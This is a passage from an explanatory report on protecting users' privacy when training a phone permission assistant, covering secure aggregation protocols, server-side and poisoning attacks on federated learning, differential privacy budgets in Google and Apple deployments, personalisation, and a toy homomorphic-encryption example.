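But Cleo's message may only be late. If her 22 arrives after the server has recovered her key, the server can add back 71 and 15 and read her update, 8. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add a second, personal mask and split its seed among the other phones too. If Cleo's personal mask is 33, her phone sends 55 instead of 22. For each user, the other phones reveal either their shares of the key or their shares of the personal mask's seed, but never both. If Cleo's 55 arrives late, adding back 71 and 15 gives the server only 41, which still hides her update.

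A malicious server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling some phones that Cleo has dropped out and others that she has not. To prevent this, the phones sign the list of remaining users and check each other's signatures before they reveal anything. The threshold for recovering a secret also has to be high. With 1,000 phones and a threshold of 667, every sum would include at least 334 other users even if 333 phones colluded with the server.

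### Costs, and protocols with fewer messages

Bonawitz and colleagues ran the basic version of the protocol, without signatures, with 1,000 simulated phones and 100,000 values per update. The run took about 28 seconds, and each phone transferred 1.15 megabytes, including about 0.78 for the update itself. Dropouts added much more work for the server than for the phones. In a separate test, the server's computing time rose from 5 seconds to 3 minutes when 10% of the phones dropped out, because it had to recompute every mask those phones shared with the others.

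For a small model, the keys and shares take up more data than the update. By the researchers' formula, a permission model with 10,000 weights would need about 256 kilobytes per phone in a group of 1,000, compared with 20 kilobytes for an unprotected update at 16 bits per weight. In a group of 100, it would need 51 kilobytes. Later protocols, starting with the one in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, pair each phone with only some of the others, so the data per phone grows much more slowly with the size of the group.

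Keeping phones online long enough is a bigger obstacle. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that having to keep phones online for several rounds has limited its use. In each round, the server must wait for slow phones. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, simulated a group of 1,000 and found that their three-round protocol finished in 37 to 55 seconds. An earlier protocol with at least nine rounds took 203 seconds or more, nearly all of it spent waiting.

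In several newer protocols, most phones send one message and can then disconnect. This is possible because the total mask can be calculated from the total seed. For example, if each mask is its seed multiplied by a public value of 11, the seeds 3 and 4 produce masks of 33 and 44. The total mask, 77, is 11 times the total seed, 7. Anyone who learns only the total seed can therefore remove the total mask, but not any single one. Real protocols replace the 11 with a large table of numbers. They also add small random errors so that nobody can calculate a seed from its mask, and scale up the updates so that rounding removes the errors at the end.

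To compute the total seed, each phone splits its own seed among a small committee of helper phones. The helpers add up the shares they receive, and the server combines their answers. *OPA* (2024) uses this design, and Ma and colleagues use a similar one. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the masks and has each phone split its update, rather than a seed, among the helpers. This was 4.6 times as fast as OPA with 100,000 phones and 100,000 weights, but it puts a heavy load on the helpers. For a million phones and a million weights, the fastest configuration would require each helper to download over 12 gigabytes per round. A slower one would need about 269 megabytes, compared with OPA's 32.

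In OPA and a related protocol, Willow, the committee's total work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the committee a short proof that the server has added everything correctly.

| Protocol | Messages from an ordinary phone | Group size | Reported or calculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | Several rounds | 1,000 | 1.15 MB per phone for 100,000 values |
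| Ma and colleagues | One | 1,000 | 166 KB per phone for about 1,000 weights, 660 KB for about 16,000 |
| Mehmood and colleagues | One upload after an exchange of keys | 50,000 | 8 MB download per helper for 10,000 weights |
| Hafezi and colleagues | One | 8 million | Committee checks a proof of under 60 KB in less than a second |

Gascón and Raykova describe a one-message protocol that Google combines with trusted hardware. Google plans to use it to measure how well safety features on Android phones work. Collecting these statistics is simpler than training a model over many rounds, but the plan suggests that the method is practical on ordinary phones.

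In the studies of profiles and local models, a few hundred people's decisions were enough for a permission assistant to learn well, so it does not need groups of millions. The overhead described above would be manageable for a group of a few hundred. Larger groups mainly help by hiding each person among more people.

### Splitting the data between two servers

Secure aggregation becomes simpler with two servers run by different organisations. In the basic scheme of *Prio* (2017), each phone splits its value into two random shares that add up to it and sends one to each server. With addition modulo 100, Ana's 5 might become 63 and 42, Ben's 2 might become 18 and 84, and Cleo's 8 might become 90 and 18. The first server's shares add up to 71 and the second's to 44, which together give 15, the sum of the three values. If a phone drops out before its shares arrive, both servers leave it out,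 and no other phone has to help.

The two servers can read every update if they combine their data, but neither can read one alone. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2024), a draft internet specification for such systems, requires at least one server to follow the protocol honestly for the updates to stay private. Ma and colleagues object that this is difficult to ensure when one organisation owns both servers, and that bringing in an outside operator adds work and risk. They point out that companies have consistently used a single server for federated learning.

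In Prio, both servers do the same amount of work. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives nearly all of it to the first, which lowers the second operator's costs. Each phone sends its masked update to the main server and only a short seed to the second, which adds up the seeds. In the basic version, the second server's work does not grow with the size of the model, so a laptop could handle it. The reported speedup over Prio is 93-fold for updates with about 262,000 values. A consumer organisation or university could afford to run such a server for a permission assistant, which would make the separation more credible than if two departments of one company ran the servers.

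### What the sum can still reveal

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the total can still contain sensitive information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with a separate weight for each word. The server could still learn that someone in the group had typed a certain word, but not who. For the permission model, the division that exposed one user's privacy profile would now return only a mixture of the group's profiles. But the specially designed neuron from the previous section would still reveal whether anyone in the group had answered a request from, for example, a dating app. If the whole group works for one employer, or a record is unusual enough to point to one person, even that may reveal too much. Adding noise to the sum can limit the leak, but makes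 the model somewhat less accurate.

A server can also learn one user's update by comparing two sums. If the total is 15 with Cleo and 7 without her, her update must be 8. In ordinary training this subtraction is less exact, because the model and the updates change between rounds. But a malicious server can send the same model twice, and even an honest-but-curious one can combine the sums from many rounds. So and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, propose controlling which users take part together. If Ana, Ben and Cleo always took part as a group or not at all, no two sums would differ by only one of them. But the server normally chooses the groups, so users have to trust it to follow this rule unless their phones can check. Dropouts can also break up a group. The helpers in a committee should answer only one request per round, or the server could ask for two overlapping sums at once.

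### Fake users and altered models

A server that can invent users can learn a real user's update without breaking any masks. If it groups Ana with 999 phones that it simulates, it can subtract their updates from the total to get hers.

Bonawitz and colleagues address this with a registry of public keys. Phones accept messages only from registered users, so the server cannot impersonate them. This helps only if the provider cannot register hundreds of fake users itself. Without a registry, phones have to trust the server to pass on everyone's keys honestly at the start. The 2016 paper suggests publicly auditing this step, handing it to a trusted third party or running it on trusted hardware. The protocol can also protect users of an honest provider from a later intruder because, according to the paper, someone who breaks into the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even with a full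 log of earlier messages.

Systems that use committees or second servers still need to keep out fake users. If the server chooses the committee members, it could also fill the committee with its own phones and recover individual updates. Mehmood and colleagues propose selecting the members with a public source of randomness that the server does not control.

Even with real users and perfect masks, a server can isolate one person's update by sending different models to different phones. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that this works in a single round, whatever the size of the group. The server sends Ana the normal model and everyone else a version that produces an update of zero, so the sum equals Ana's update.

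If the permission network uses ReLU neurons, the server could do this by giving all 100 hidden neurons such low biases that they are never active. The other phones would return no change for any weight except the output neuron's bias. Almost every number in the sum would come from Ana, and the server could then try any of the attacks on individual updates.

Phones can easily detect an update of zeros and withhold it. A second attack by Pasquini and colleagues is harder to detect because it interferes with as few as two of the model's weights. The server trains Ana's copy so that these weights change only if her data contain a chosen record, and keeps them from changing in everyone else's copy. In tests on images, the attack detected the record whenever it was present. The attack was right about 99% of the time overall when phones trained on up to 128 images at once.

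The best defence is to make the masks depend on the model. Ana's and Ben's phones would derive their shared mask from both their common seed and the weights they received. If the weights differed, Ana's phone might add 40 while Ben's subtracted 93, and the sum would be meaningless. This adds no extra round, but it needs a trustworthy registry of keys. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou similarly derive their public table from the model. If the system has a committee of helpers, phones could send them a fingerprint of the model they received, and the helpers could exclude any phone whose fingerprint differs from the majority's, though fake users could form that majority.

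These checks ensure that everyone receives the same model, but not that the model is harmless. A server can still send all phones a model designed to extract data, although the data it gets then describes the group instead of Ana. Noise that the server is supposed to add after aggregation does not help, because a malicious server can leave it out.

### Hidden updates are harder to check

Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking individual updates for malicious ones. A game company might join the training with its own phones and try to teach the assistant to allow location requests. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can submit any values when the server cannot see individual updates.

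In the earlier example, the shared weight settled at 0.375, so the assistant refused location requests from games. Suppose 1,000 phones now take part with equal influence, and one of them submits a change of 200. The average rises by 0.2 to 0.575, and everyone's assistant starts to allow these requests. A server that saw the individual updates would immediately reject the 200.

A phone can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within limits without revealing it. With a range proof, for example, the phone can show that a hidden number is between 0 and 15. It commits cryptographically to four binary digits, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. A norm check limits the size of the whole update, measured for instance as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

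Ma and colleagues combine both kinds of check with secure aggregation. The server discards updates with invalid proofs and continues with the rest, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the round. A phone's share of the work, run on a recent Apple laptop processor, took about 1 second for 1,000 weights and 15 seconds for 16,000, which should be acceptable for a permission model that trains overnight. But their tests limited each weight change to whole numbers from −6 to 6, and it is unclear how much accuracy a permission model would lose from such coarse rounding.

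Limits on each phone's update make poisoning slower and harder but don't rule it out. If no phone can change the weight by more than 0.5, one attacker among 1,000 phones can move the average by only 0.0005 per round, but a larger group can still succeed by repeating the push. When the weight is 0.5, each honest phone pulls it back by 0.0625 on average, so it takes eight of them to offset one attacker who pushes by 0.5. If more than one phone in nine is malicious, every user's assistant will eventually allow games to read the location. Attackers need even fewer phones if they can exaggerate how many decisions they hold, so the system also has to limit how many each phone can claim.

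A tighter limit would require more attackers, but it would also restrict honest users with unusual preferences. Ben allows 90% of these requests, so his phone would send a change of about 0.26 from a shared weight of 0.375. A limit of 0.1 would cut his influence by more than half. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which norm limits stopped many severe attacks, but acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can stay within the limits. For instance, an attacker might change only how the model treats one kind of app at night. A server that could see each update might still miss an attack, since the malicious updates in Mo and colleagues' experiments got past every filter.

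It is also hard to protect against dishonest users and a malicious server at once. Ma and colleagues prove privacy only against an honest-but-curious server. They argue that the usual way of proving privacy against a malicious server fails when phones must also prove that their updates are valid. They also argue that earlier single-server systems that claimed to protect against both had no formal proof. The strongest versions of Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's two-server protocol offer both protections, as long as the servers do not collude.

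A provider can also test each new shared model on decisions from paid volunteers and discard a round that makes the model much more permissive. This requires no access to individual updates, but it can miss changes that affect only rare requests. The phone could also ask its user before granting a sensitive permission that the previous model would not have allowed.

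## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy guarantees that a released result, such as a trained model, would be almost as likely if any one person had not taken part. Its drawback is the random noise it adds, which does little harm with many thousands of people but can overwhelm what a model learns from 93. Differential privacy limits what a sum or a finished model can reveal about the people whose data produced it, which secure aggregation does not do.

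### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that involves chance, such as training a permission model and adding noise to it. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one particular person. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

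The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets how far the two probabilities may differ. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, Ana's participation can make a result at most 11% more likely. The limit is a factor of 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and a factor of 22,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. The second number, $\delta$, allows a small exception to this limit. $\delta$ has to be far below one divided by the number of users, because a system that published each person's full record with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition.

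The same guarantee also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker studies the shared model to work out who took part, and wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of the people who did not. As Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, explain, if $\delta$ is zero the attacker can correctly flag at most this share of the participants:

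$$\min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\right\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can correctly identify at most 0.27% of training records. In an unprotected system, the best attack Bai and colleagues tested identified 76% at the same false-positive rate. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, and further processing of the released model cannot weaken it.

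Differential privacy does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions from general patterns. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) give the example of learning that most people named Joe enjoy a certain coffee. Leaving any one Joe out of the data would hardly change this finding, but the finding would still suggest something about him. Likewise, if the permission model shows that most people refuse games their location, the provider can guess that Ana does too, whether or not she joined. The guarantee also covers only what the system releases, so it does not protect raw decisions that a hacker copies from a server.

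### Local, central and distributed noise

Suppose a provider wants to know what share of users would let a game read their location. Each user has one yes-or-no answer. If $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, changing one user's answer can make any result at most three times as likely.

In the local model, each phone adds noise before it sends anything. With a method called randomised response, the phone reports the true answer with probability

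$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. A reported "yes" is then exactly three times as likely from someone who means yes as from someone who means no. The server cannot rely on any single report, but it can correct the total. If a share $p$ of users mean yes, the expected share of reported yeses is $r = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{p}{2}$, so the server estimates $p$ as $2r - \frac{1}{2}$. For example, if 45% of the reports are "yes", the estimate is 40%.

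Doubling $r$ also doubles its error. If the participants are a random sample of all users, the standard error of the estimate is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.10 for 93 people and 0.001 for a million. An estimate of 40% from 93 people could easily be off by ten percentage points. Half of that error would remain even if everyone answered truthfully, because the sample is small.

In the central model, the server collects the true answers and adds noise to the count before releasing it. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.29 people. Dividing by 93 gives an added error of only 0.014.

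In the distributed model, each phone adds a small part of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. If each of the 93 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13, the total noise has the same standard deviation of 1.29. One phone's noise is too small to protect its user on its own, so the guarantee depends on the aggregation. If some phones drop out or collude with the server, the remaining phones' noise has to be enough, so in practice each phone adds somewhat more than its share.

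| Model | Whom the user must trust | Error from noise alone, 93 users | Error from noise alone, a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The software on the phone | up to 0.09 | up to 0.0009 |
| Central | Also the provider, which holds every true answer | 0.014 | 0.0000013 |
| Distributed | Also the aggregation protocol and enough honest phones | about 0.014 | about 0.0000013 |

Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes a practical case of this trade-off. Apple wanted to learn what people photograph at popular places. It first used local noise, but this revealed only the most prominent patterns. It then combined weaker local noise with secure aggregation across two servers, each of which also adds noise, so users need not trust either server.

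### Why the guarantee must cover the whole user

The definition compares datasets with and without one person, but a developer can also apply it to datasets with and without one decision. The formula stays the same, but the protection becomes much weaker. According to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), if $t$ records change together, the privacy budget becomes $t \cdot \varepsilon$.

The 93 volunteers in the permission studies made about 700 decisions each. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per decision therefore weakens to about $\varepsilon = 700$ across all of a user's decisions, and $e^{700}$ has more than 300 digits. Such a system could hide whether Ana refused one game's request on Tuesday but still reveal that she refuses nearly every request.

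To protect the user with $\varepsilon = 1$ by the same rule, the developer would have to set the budget per decision to 1/700, which means 700 times as much noise in a count. Limiting what each person contributes is usually better. Apple's photo system, for instance, picks one random combination of place and category from a user's library. A permission assistant could pick one decision per user, but would then lose most of what it could learn. Federated training can limit contributions with less waste, because a phone can summarise all its decisions in one update of limited size.

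### Private federated training

Private federated training adds two steps, clipping and noise, to ordinary federated averaging. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the common method, which works as follows for the permission model.

1. Each phone computes its update $u$ from its user's decisions.
2. The phone clips the update. If the length $\lVert u \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, exceeds a limit $C$, the phone shrinks the whole update to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
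3. The server, or a secure aggregation protocol, adds up the clipped updates.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every entry of the sum, where $z$ is the noise multiplier, and divides by the number of users $n$.
5. The provider adds up the privacy loss from all rounds.

Clipping makes the guarantee cover the user, because someone with 700 decisions can move the sum no further than someone with three. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, warn that private training can be slow if a server has to clip every training example's contribution separately, but clipping takes little work here because each phone clips only one update.

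The noise is harder to afford. For a model with $d$ parameters, the noise in the average update has a typical length of

$$\frac{zC\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

With 5,000 parameters, a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the average update has a length of about 0.76 for 93 users and 0.007 for 10,000. The average of the clipped updates can't be longer than 1 before noise is added, and it is usually much shorter because users' updates point in different directions. With 93 users, the noise could easily be larger than the average itself. Cutting the model to 100 parameters would reduce the noise for the same 93 users to about 0.11.

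Those figures are for one round. To add up the privacy loss over several rounds, engineers often use zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise and expresses the budget as a number $\rho$. A round with noise multiplier $z$ uses $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, and these values add up across rounds. One round with a multiplier of 1 uses 0.5, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 if $\delta$ is 0.00001. If every user takes part in 20 rounds, $\rho$ rises to 10 and $\varepsilon$ to about 28. To keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 4.4, the provider would have to raise the multiplier to $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. The noise in each round would then be 3.4 for 93 users, which is far too much for a useful result, but only 0.03 for 10,000.

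A provider can also reduce the cost by using each person's data in fewer rounds. This requires many more people than one round needs.

### What Google and Apple have deployed

Google trains the word predictions in Gboard, its Android keyboard, with differential privacy. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that does the training on trusted hardware. A new English model had a privacy budget of $\rho = 0.215$, compared with 0.641 for the production model. At a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, these correspond to $\varepsilon$ values of roughly 4 and 8. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which people modified the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

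According to the formula for Gaussian noise, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-participants could correctly flag at most about 12% of participants under the old privacy budget and 5% under the new one.

Most of the improvement came from scheduling. In the old system, phones took part when they were charging and on Wi-Fi, so some took part far more often than others. After 5,000 rounds, one device might have contributed eight times. The new system collects encrypted data from all devices, then spreads it evenly over the rounds, so no device contributes more than three times. For the same privacy budget of $\rho = 0.232$, the required noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16. The scheduling also reached more people. A Japanese model trained the old way used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices, while the new system used 17.8 million uploads.

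Each round used 6,500 devices, and Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way. By the formula above, the noise in a single round for a model that large would be about 2.5 times the clipping limit. The model can still learn because Google's method correlates the noise between rounds so that much of it cancels, and because a consistent pattern builds up over thousands of rounds. High noise in one round therefore suggests that a design may fail, but only testing the finished model can show whether it works.

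Apple's older systems add noise locally. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* expresses their published privacy budgets per user per day. The table combines that list with the figures above.

| System | Budget | Protected unit | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, English model (2026) | $\rho$ = 0.232, or $\varepsilon$ between 4 and 5 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | One device, for the whole training | 11.8 million uploads |
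| Gboard, discovery of new words | $\varepsilon$ = 10 locally; 0.32 centrally at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | One word, with up to 60 words per user in 60 days | Not listed |
| Apple, emoji, keyboard, health and browser statistics | $\varepsilon$ = 2 to 16 per feature, locally | One user's data for one day | Not listed |
| Apple Photos, popular scenes | $\varepsilon$ = 1, $\delta = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Not stated | Groups of 150,000 devices |

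The budgets in this table cannot be ranked by $\varepsilon$ alone. The photo system has a low $\varepsilon$, but the protected unit is not stated, so readers can't tell whether the guarantee covers a person or a single photo. Apple also acknowledges that the guarantee applies to one set of statistics at a time and that Apple has not yet accounted for several sets together.

Apple has since extended the approach to its generative AI features. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple explains how it finds popular requests for Genmoji, emoji that a model draws from a description. It checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on randomly chosen phones, which sometimes send a random answer. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that it can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. For longer texts, it sends phones a set of artificial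 emails in numerical form. Each phone picks the one closest to its user's recent emails and sends back a noisy vote. From these votes, Apple learns only which artificial emails are popular overall.

A privacy assistant could use the second method. A provider could write a few dozen typical privacy profiles, let each phone choose the closest one and collect noisy votes. The provider would learn which profiles are common without receiving anyone's decisions. Apple gives no $\varepsilon$ for these features, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the protection is. According to a notice from Apple (2026), the company collects such trends only from people who have agreed to share device analytics.

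### How to judge a provider's claim

NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations assess such claims. The draft by Near and Darais arranges the questions as a pyramid in which each level depends on the ones below. The top covers the privacy budget and the protected unit. The middle covers the correctness of the algorithms, security, and possible leaks through side channels such as computation time. The base covers access control, the threat model and the collection of the raw data.

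Suppose a provider advertises a permission assistant "with differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 1$". Following the pyramid, a buyer should ask:

- Does the budget cover one decision, one day, one device or one person, and what is $\delta$?
- Does it cover one round, one version of the model, or everything the provider will ever release?
- Who adds the noise, and could that party read the data first?
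- Does the provider use an established software library, and can outsiders inspect the code?
- What raw data does the provider keep, and who can access it?

According to Near and Darais, current consensus is that an $\varepsilon$ of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Between 1 and 20, where many real systems lie, the strength of the protection depends on the situation. They also warn that two guarantees with the same $\varepsilon$ are not directly comparable if they differ in $\delta$ or in the protected unit.

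OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* makes such comparisons easier by collecting details of real systems. It sorts them into tiers by how much information is available. The tiers don't measure the quality of the protection. Harvard's engineering school, whose researchers helped develop the registry, notes that companies such as Apple and Microsoft reported their own entries.

### Keeping the personal part of the model local

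Noise in a shared model does less damage if each phone can correct it. Bietti and colleagues studied a model with two parts, in which the prediction for user $i$ and a request with features $x$ is

$$(w + \theta_i) \cdot x$$

All users share the parameters $w$, while user $i$'s own parameters $\theta_i$ never leave their phone. In each round, the phone updates $\theta_i$ without noise and sends only a clipped gradient for $w$, to which the server adds noise. A setting $\alpha$ controls how fast $w$ changes compared with $\theta_i$. When $\alpha$ is zero, all learning is local, and as $\alpha$ grows, more of the learning happens in $w$.

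In the earlier example, Ana allows 20% of games to read her location, Ben allows 90%, and the shared weight is 0.375. If noise raises the weight to 0.475, Ben's phone can learn a correction of 0.425 to reach 0.9, and Ana's can learn −0.275 to reach 0.2. Neither correction uses any privacy budget. Even if all the other users pooled their data and personal models, the guarantee would still protect Ana, provided she did not reveal her own $\theta_i$. But a permission assistant reveals a little of $\theta_i$ with every request, because the app sees whether the phone granted it.

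The mathematical analysis shows when sharing is worthwhile. The part of the error that comes from privacy noise grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{d \ln(1/\delta)}}{N\varepsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of users and $d$ the number of shared parameters. It does not shrink when each user has more decisions to learn from, whereas the error of purely local learning does. There is therefore a point at which local learning wins. For users who all have the same preferences, Bietti and colleagues put it at roughly

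$$n \approx \frac{N(N-1)\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{d\,G^2 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

decisions per user, where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradients vary and $G$ is their maximum size. Take 5,000 shared parameters, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and, for simplicity, $\sigma = G$. With 93 users, the threshold is less than one decision, so private sharing would hardly ever pay. With 10,000 users, it is about 1,700 decisions, well above the volunteers' 700, so sharing would help. The formula leaves out constant factors, and local learning should win earlier if people's preferences differ. The numbers are at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

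The experiments support this. In one, a model had to predict the tags on questions from 500 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 300 to 500 questions per user. A mixture of shared and personal learning worked best without noise, but with enough noise to meet a reasonable privacy budget, models that relied heavily on the shared part deteriorated quickly and mostly personal ones did best. In another experiment, 1,000 people's handwritten digits had so much in common that purely local learning did poorly, and personalisation improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy less.

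A third test most resembles the permission network because it used a neural network with shared lower layers and a partly personal output layer. Purely local learning failed because the shared layers kept their random starting values. Learning useful shared layers required some privacy budget, but relying less on the shared part still helped at strict budgets. A provider could avoid using that budget by training the lower layers on paid volunteers' decisions, as in the local design, and letting each phone train only the output layer.

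Permission decisions vary more from person to person than handwriting does, so the Stack Overflow result is probably the better guide. But nobody seems to have tested the method on privacy decisions.

### Large budgets, repeated collection and unusual users

Critics object that many real budgets are too large to mean much. Cummings and colleagues, several of whom work at companies that use differential privacy, write that many large deployments ended up with parameters that provide "little if any meaningful privacy". *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), for example, defends budgets of 10 to 15 for predicting heart disease, arguing that an $\varepsilon$ below 1 typically leaves predictions no better than chance. But with its chosen $\varepsilon$ of 13.4, the formula for attacks would allow an attacker to identify more than 99.99% of participants at a false-positive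 rate of 1%, so the definition guarantees practically nothing, even if real attacks are much less successful.

Terada and colleagues reply that a large $\varepsilon$ can result from how people report the guarantee. For its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau published an $\varepsilon$ of 19.61, converted from a privacy budget in $\rho$. The conversion lost much of the original guarantee. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original guarantee limits an attacker as strictly as a pure $\varepsilon$ of 4.25 would, and at 5%, as strictly as a pure $\varepsilon$ of 2.94.

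This reply is correct but only partly reassuring, because an $\varepsilon$ of 4.25 still allows an attacker to find up to 70% of participants while wrongly flagging 1% of non-participants. The reply also doesn't help a system whose budget is large before any conversion. Providers should therefore publish the original budget and the attack rates it permits. They should treat tests with simulated attacks as a supplement, since one failed attack does not rule out a better one.

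Repeated collection is a more serious problem for an assistant, because people's preferences are stable. If Ana's phone gave a freshly randomised answer about games every day with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the majority answer after 30 days would be right 99.7% of the time. The daily budget would look modest, but it would add up to 33. Apple's emoji statistics have a daily budget of 4, or up to 120 a month. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) appears to be the first systematic study of how Apple used its budget. Apple had not disclosed the budget at the time, despite requests from academics and campaigners.

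Adding up the daily budgets gives an upper limit on the privacy loss. The real loss may be smaller when the data change from day to day or when the server cannot link one day's answers to the next. Apple says it removes identifiers to prevent such linking, but users then depend on how the company handles the data as well as on the mathematics. A phone can protect its user better by randomising an answer once and repeating it, so that averaging reveals nothing new. It can also keep its own lifetime budget and stop contributing when that runs out. Since a permission model seems to need only a few hundred people, a provider with many users could ask different ones each time.

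The third objection is that noise and clipping make the model worse for unusual users. If $k$ people all push the model in the same direction, they move the sum by at most $kC$, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $zC$. With Gboard's noise multiplier of $z = 5.16$, the noise would hide the effect of two people in any one round, but a few hundred would stand out clearly. Liu and colleagues found a profile with only two very strict participants. A private model could hardly learn that profile, and should not, because learning it would expose them. Clipping also reduces unusual users' influence, just as a tight limit on updates would reduce Ben's. Near and Darais also warn that some private algorithms can create or magnify bias.

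More users would help small groups, but not a person whose preferences no one else shares. The best remedy for the remaining cases is again to keep personal learning on the phone, where the assistant can learn Ana's strict preferences even if no one shares them. New users with unusual preferences still start with a model that suits the majority. A provider could offer them a strict profile written by hand and check the model's accuracy separately for strict and permissive volunteers instead of relying on an average.

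How much accuracy loss is acceptable also depends on the alternative. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules had limited Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier. Differential privacy let Microsoft train on recent data, so the fair comparison was with a model trained on the old data.

Noise cannot protect a request that a server has to answer for one user. If Ana's phone randomised the answer with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the assistant would get a quarter of her requests wrong, and these errors would not average out as they do across many users. To decide on her behalf without learning about her, the server would need the exact details in a form it cannot read.

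## Can a server decide on data it cannot read?

A server can decide on data it cannot read, and calculating a simple permission score this way takes a fraction of a second. Running a language model this way takes far longer. In a November 2026 test, a server with one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) needed about 95 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words.

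The provider wants to keep its model secret, and the user wants to keep her request private. With homomorphic encryption, the phone encrypts the request and the server computes on it without decrypting it. With multi-party computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking part of the request and compute the answer together. Neither method is necessary if the phone can run the model and the provider is willing to put it there. The Berkeley permission classifier takes up less than 10 kilobytes, so a provider would need a commercial reason to keep it on a server. Both methods are more useful for models too large for a phone.

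### A permission score under encryption

Suppose the provider's model uses three yes-or-no facts about a request: whether the app is visible on the screen, whether it is a game, and whether the user has allowed a similar request before. The weights are 2, −3 and 1, the offset is −1, and a positive score means "allow". Ana opens a taxi app that asks for her location, and she has allowed such requests before. The input is (1, 0, 1), so the score is

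$$2 \cdot 1 + (-3) \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 - 1 = 2$$

A toy encryption scheme shows how the server can compute this score without seeing the input. Ana's phone has a secret key, 123, and all results wrap around to stay between 0 and 999. To encrypt an input $x$, the phone picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and calculates

$$b = 123a + 50x + e$$

It sends the server $a$ and $b$. The factor of 50 keeps the inputs far enough apart that small errors do not matter.

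| Input | $x$ | $a$ | $e$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App is visible | 1 | 17 | 2 | 143 |
| App is a game | 0 | 40 | −1 | 919 |
| Allowed before | 1 | 8 | 1 | 35 |

The server does not know the key, so it cannot subtract $123a$ to find the input. It applies the weights to both numbers and adds the offset, scaled by 50, to the second:

$$2 \cdot 17 - 3 \cdot 40 + 8 = -78 \rightarrow 922$$

$$2 \cdot 143 - 3 \cdot 919 + 35 - 50 = -2486 \rightarrow 514$$

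The pair (922, 514) is an encrypted 2. Ana's phone subtracts 123 × 922 from 514, which wraps around to 108, then divides by 50 and rounds to get 2. The score is positive, so the assistant allows the request.

Anyone could break this version by trying all 1,000 keys. Real schemes replace the single numbers with long polynomials. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Each ciphertext (encrypted message) holds up to 32,768 values that the server can process at once.

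### Noise and comparisons

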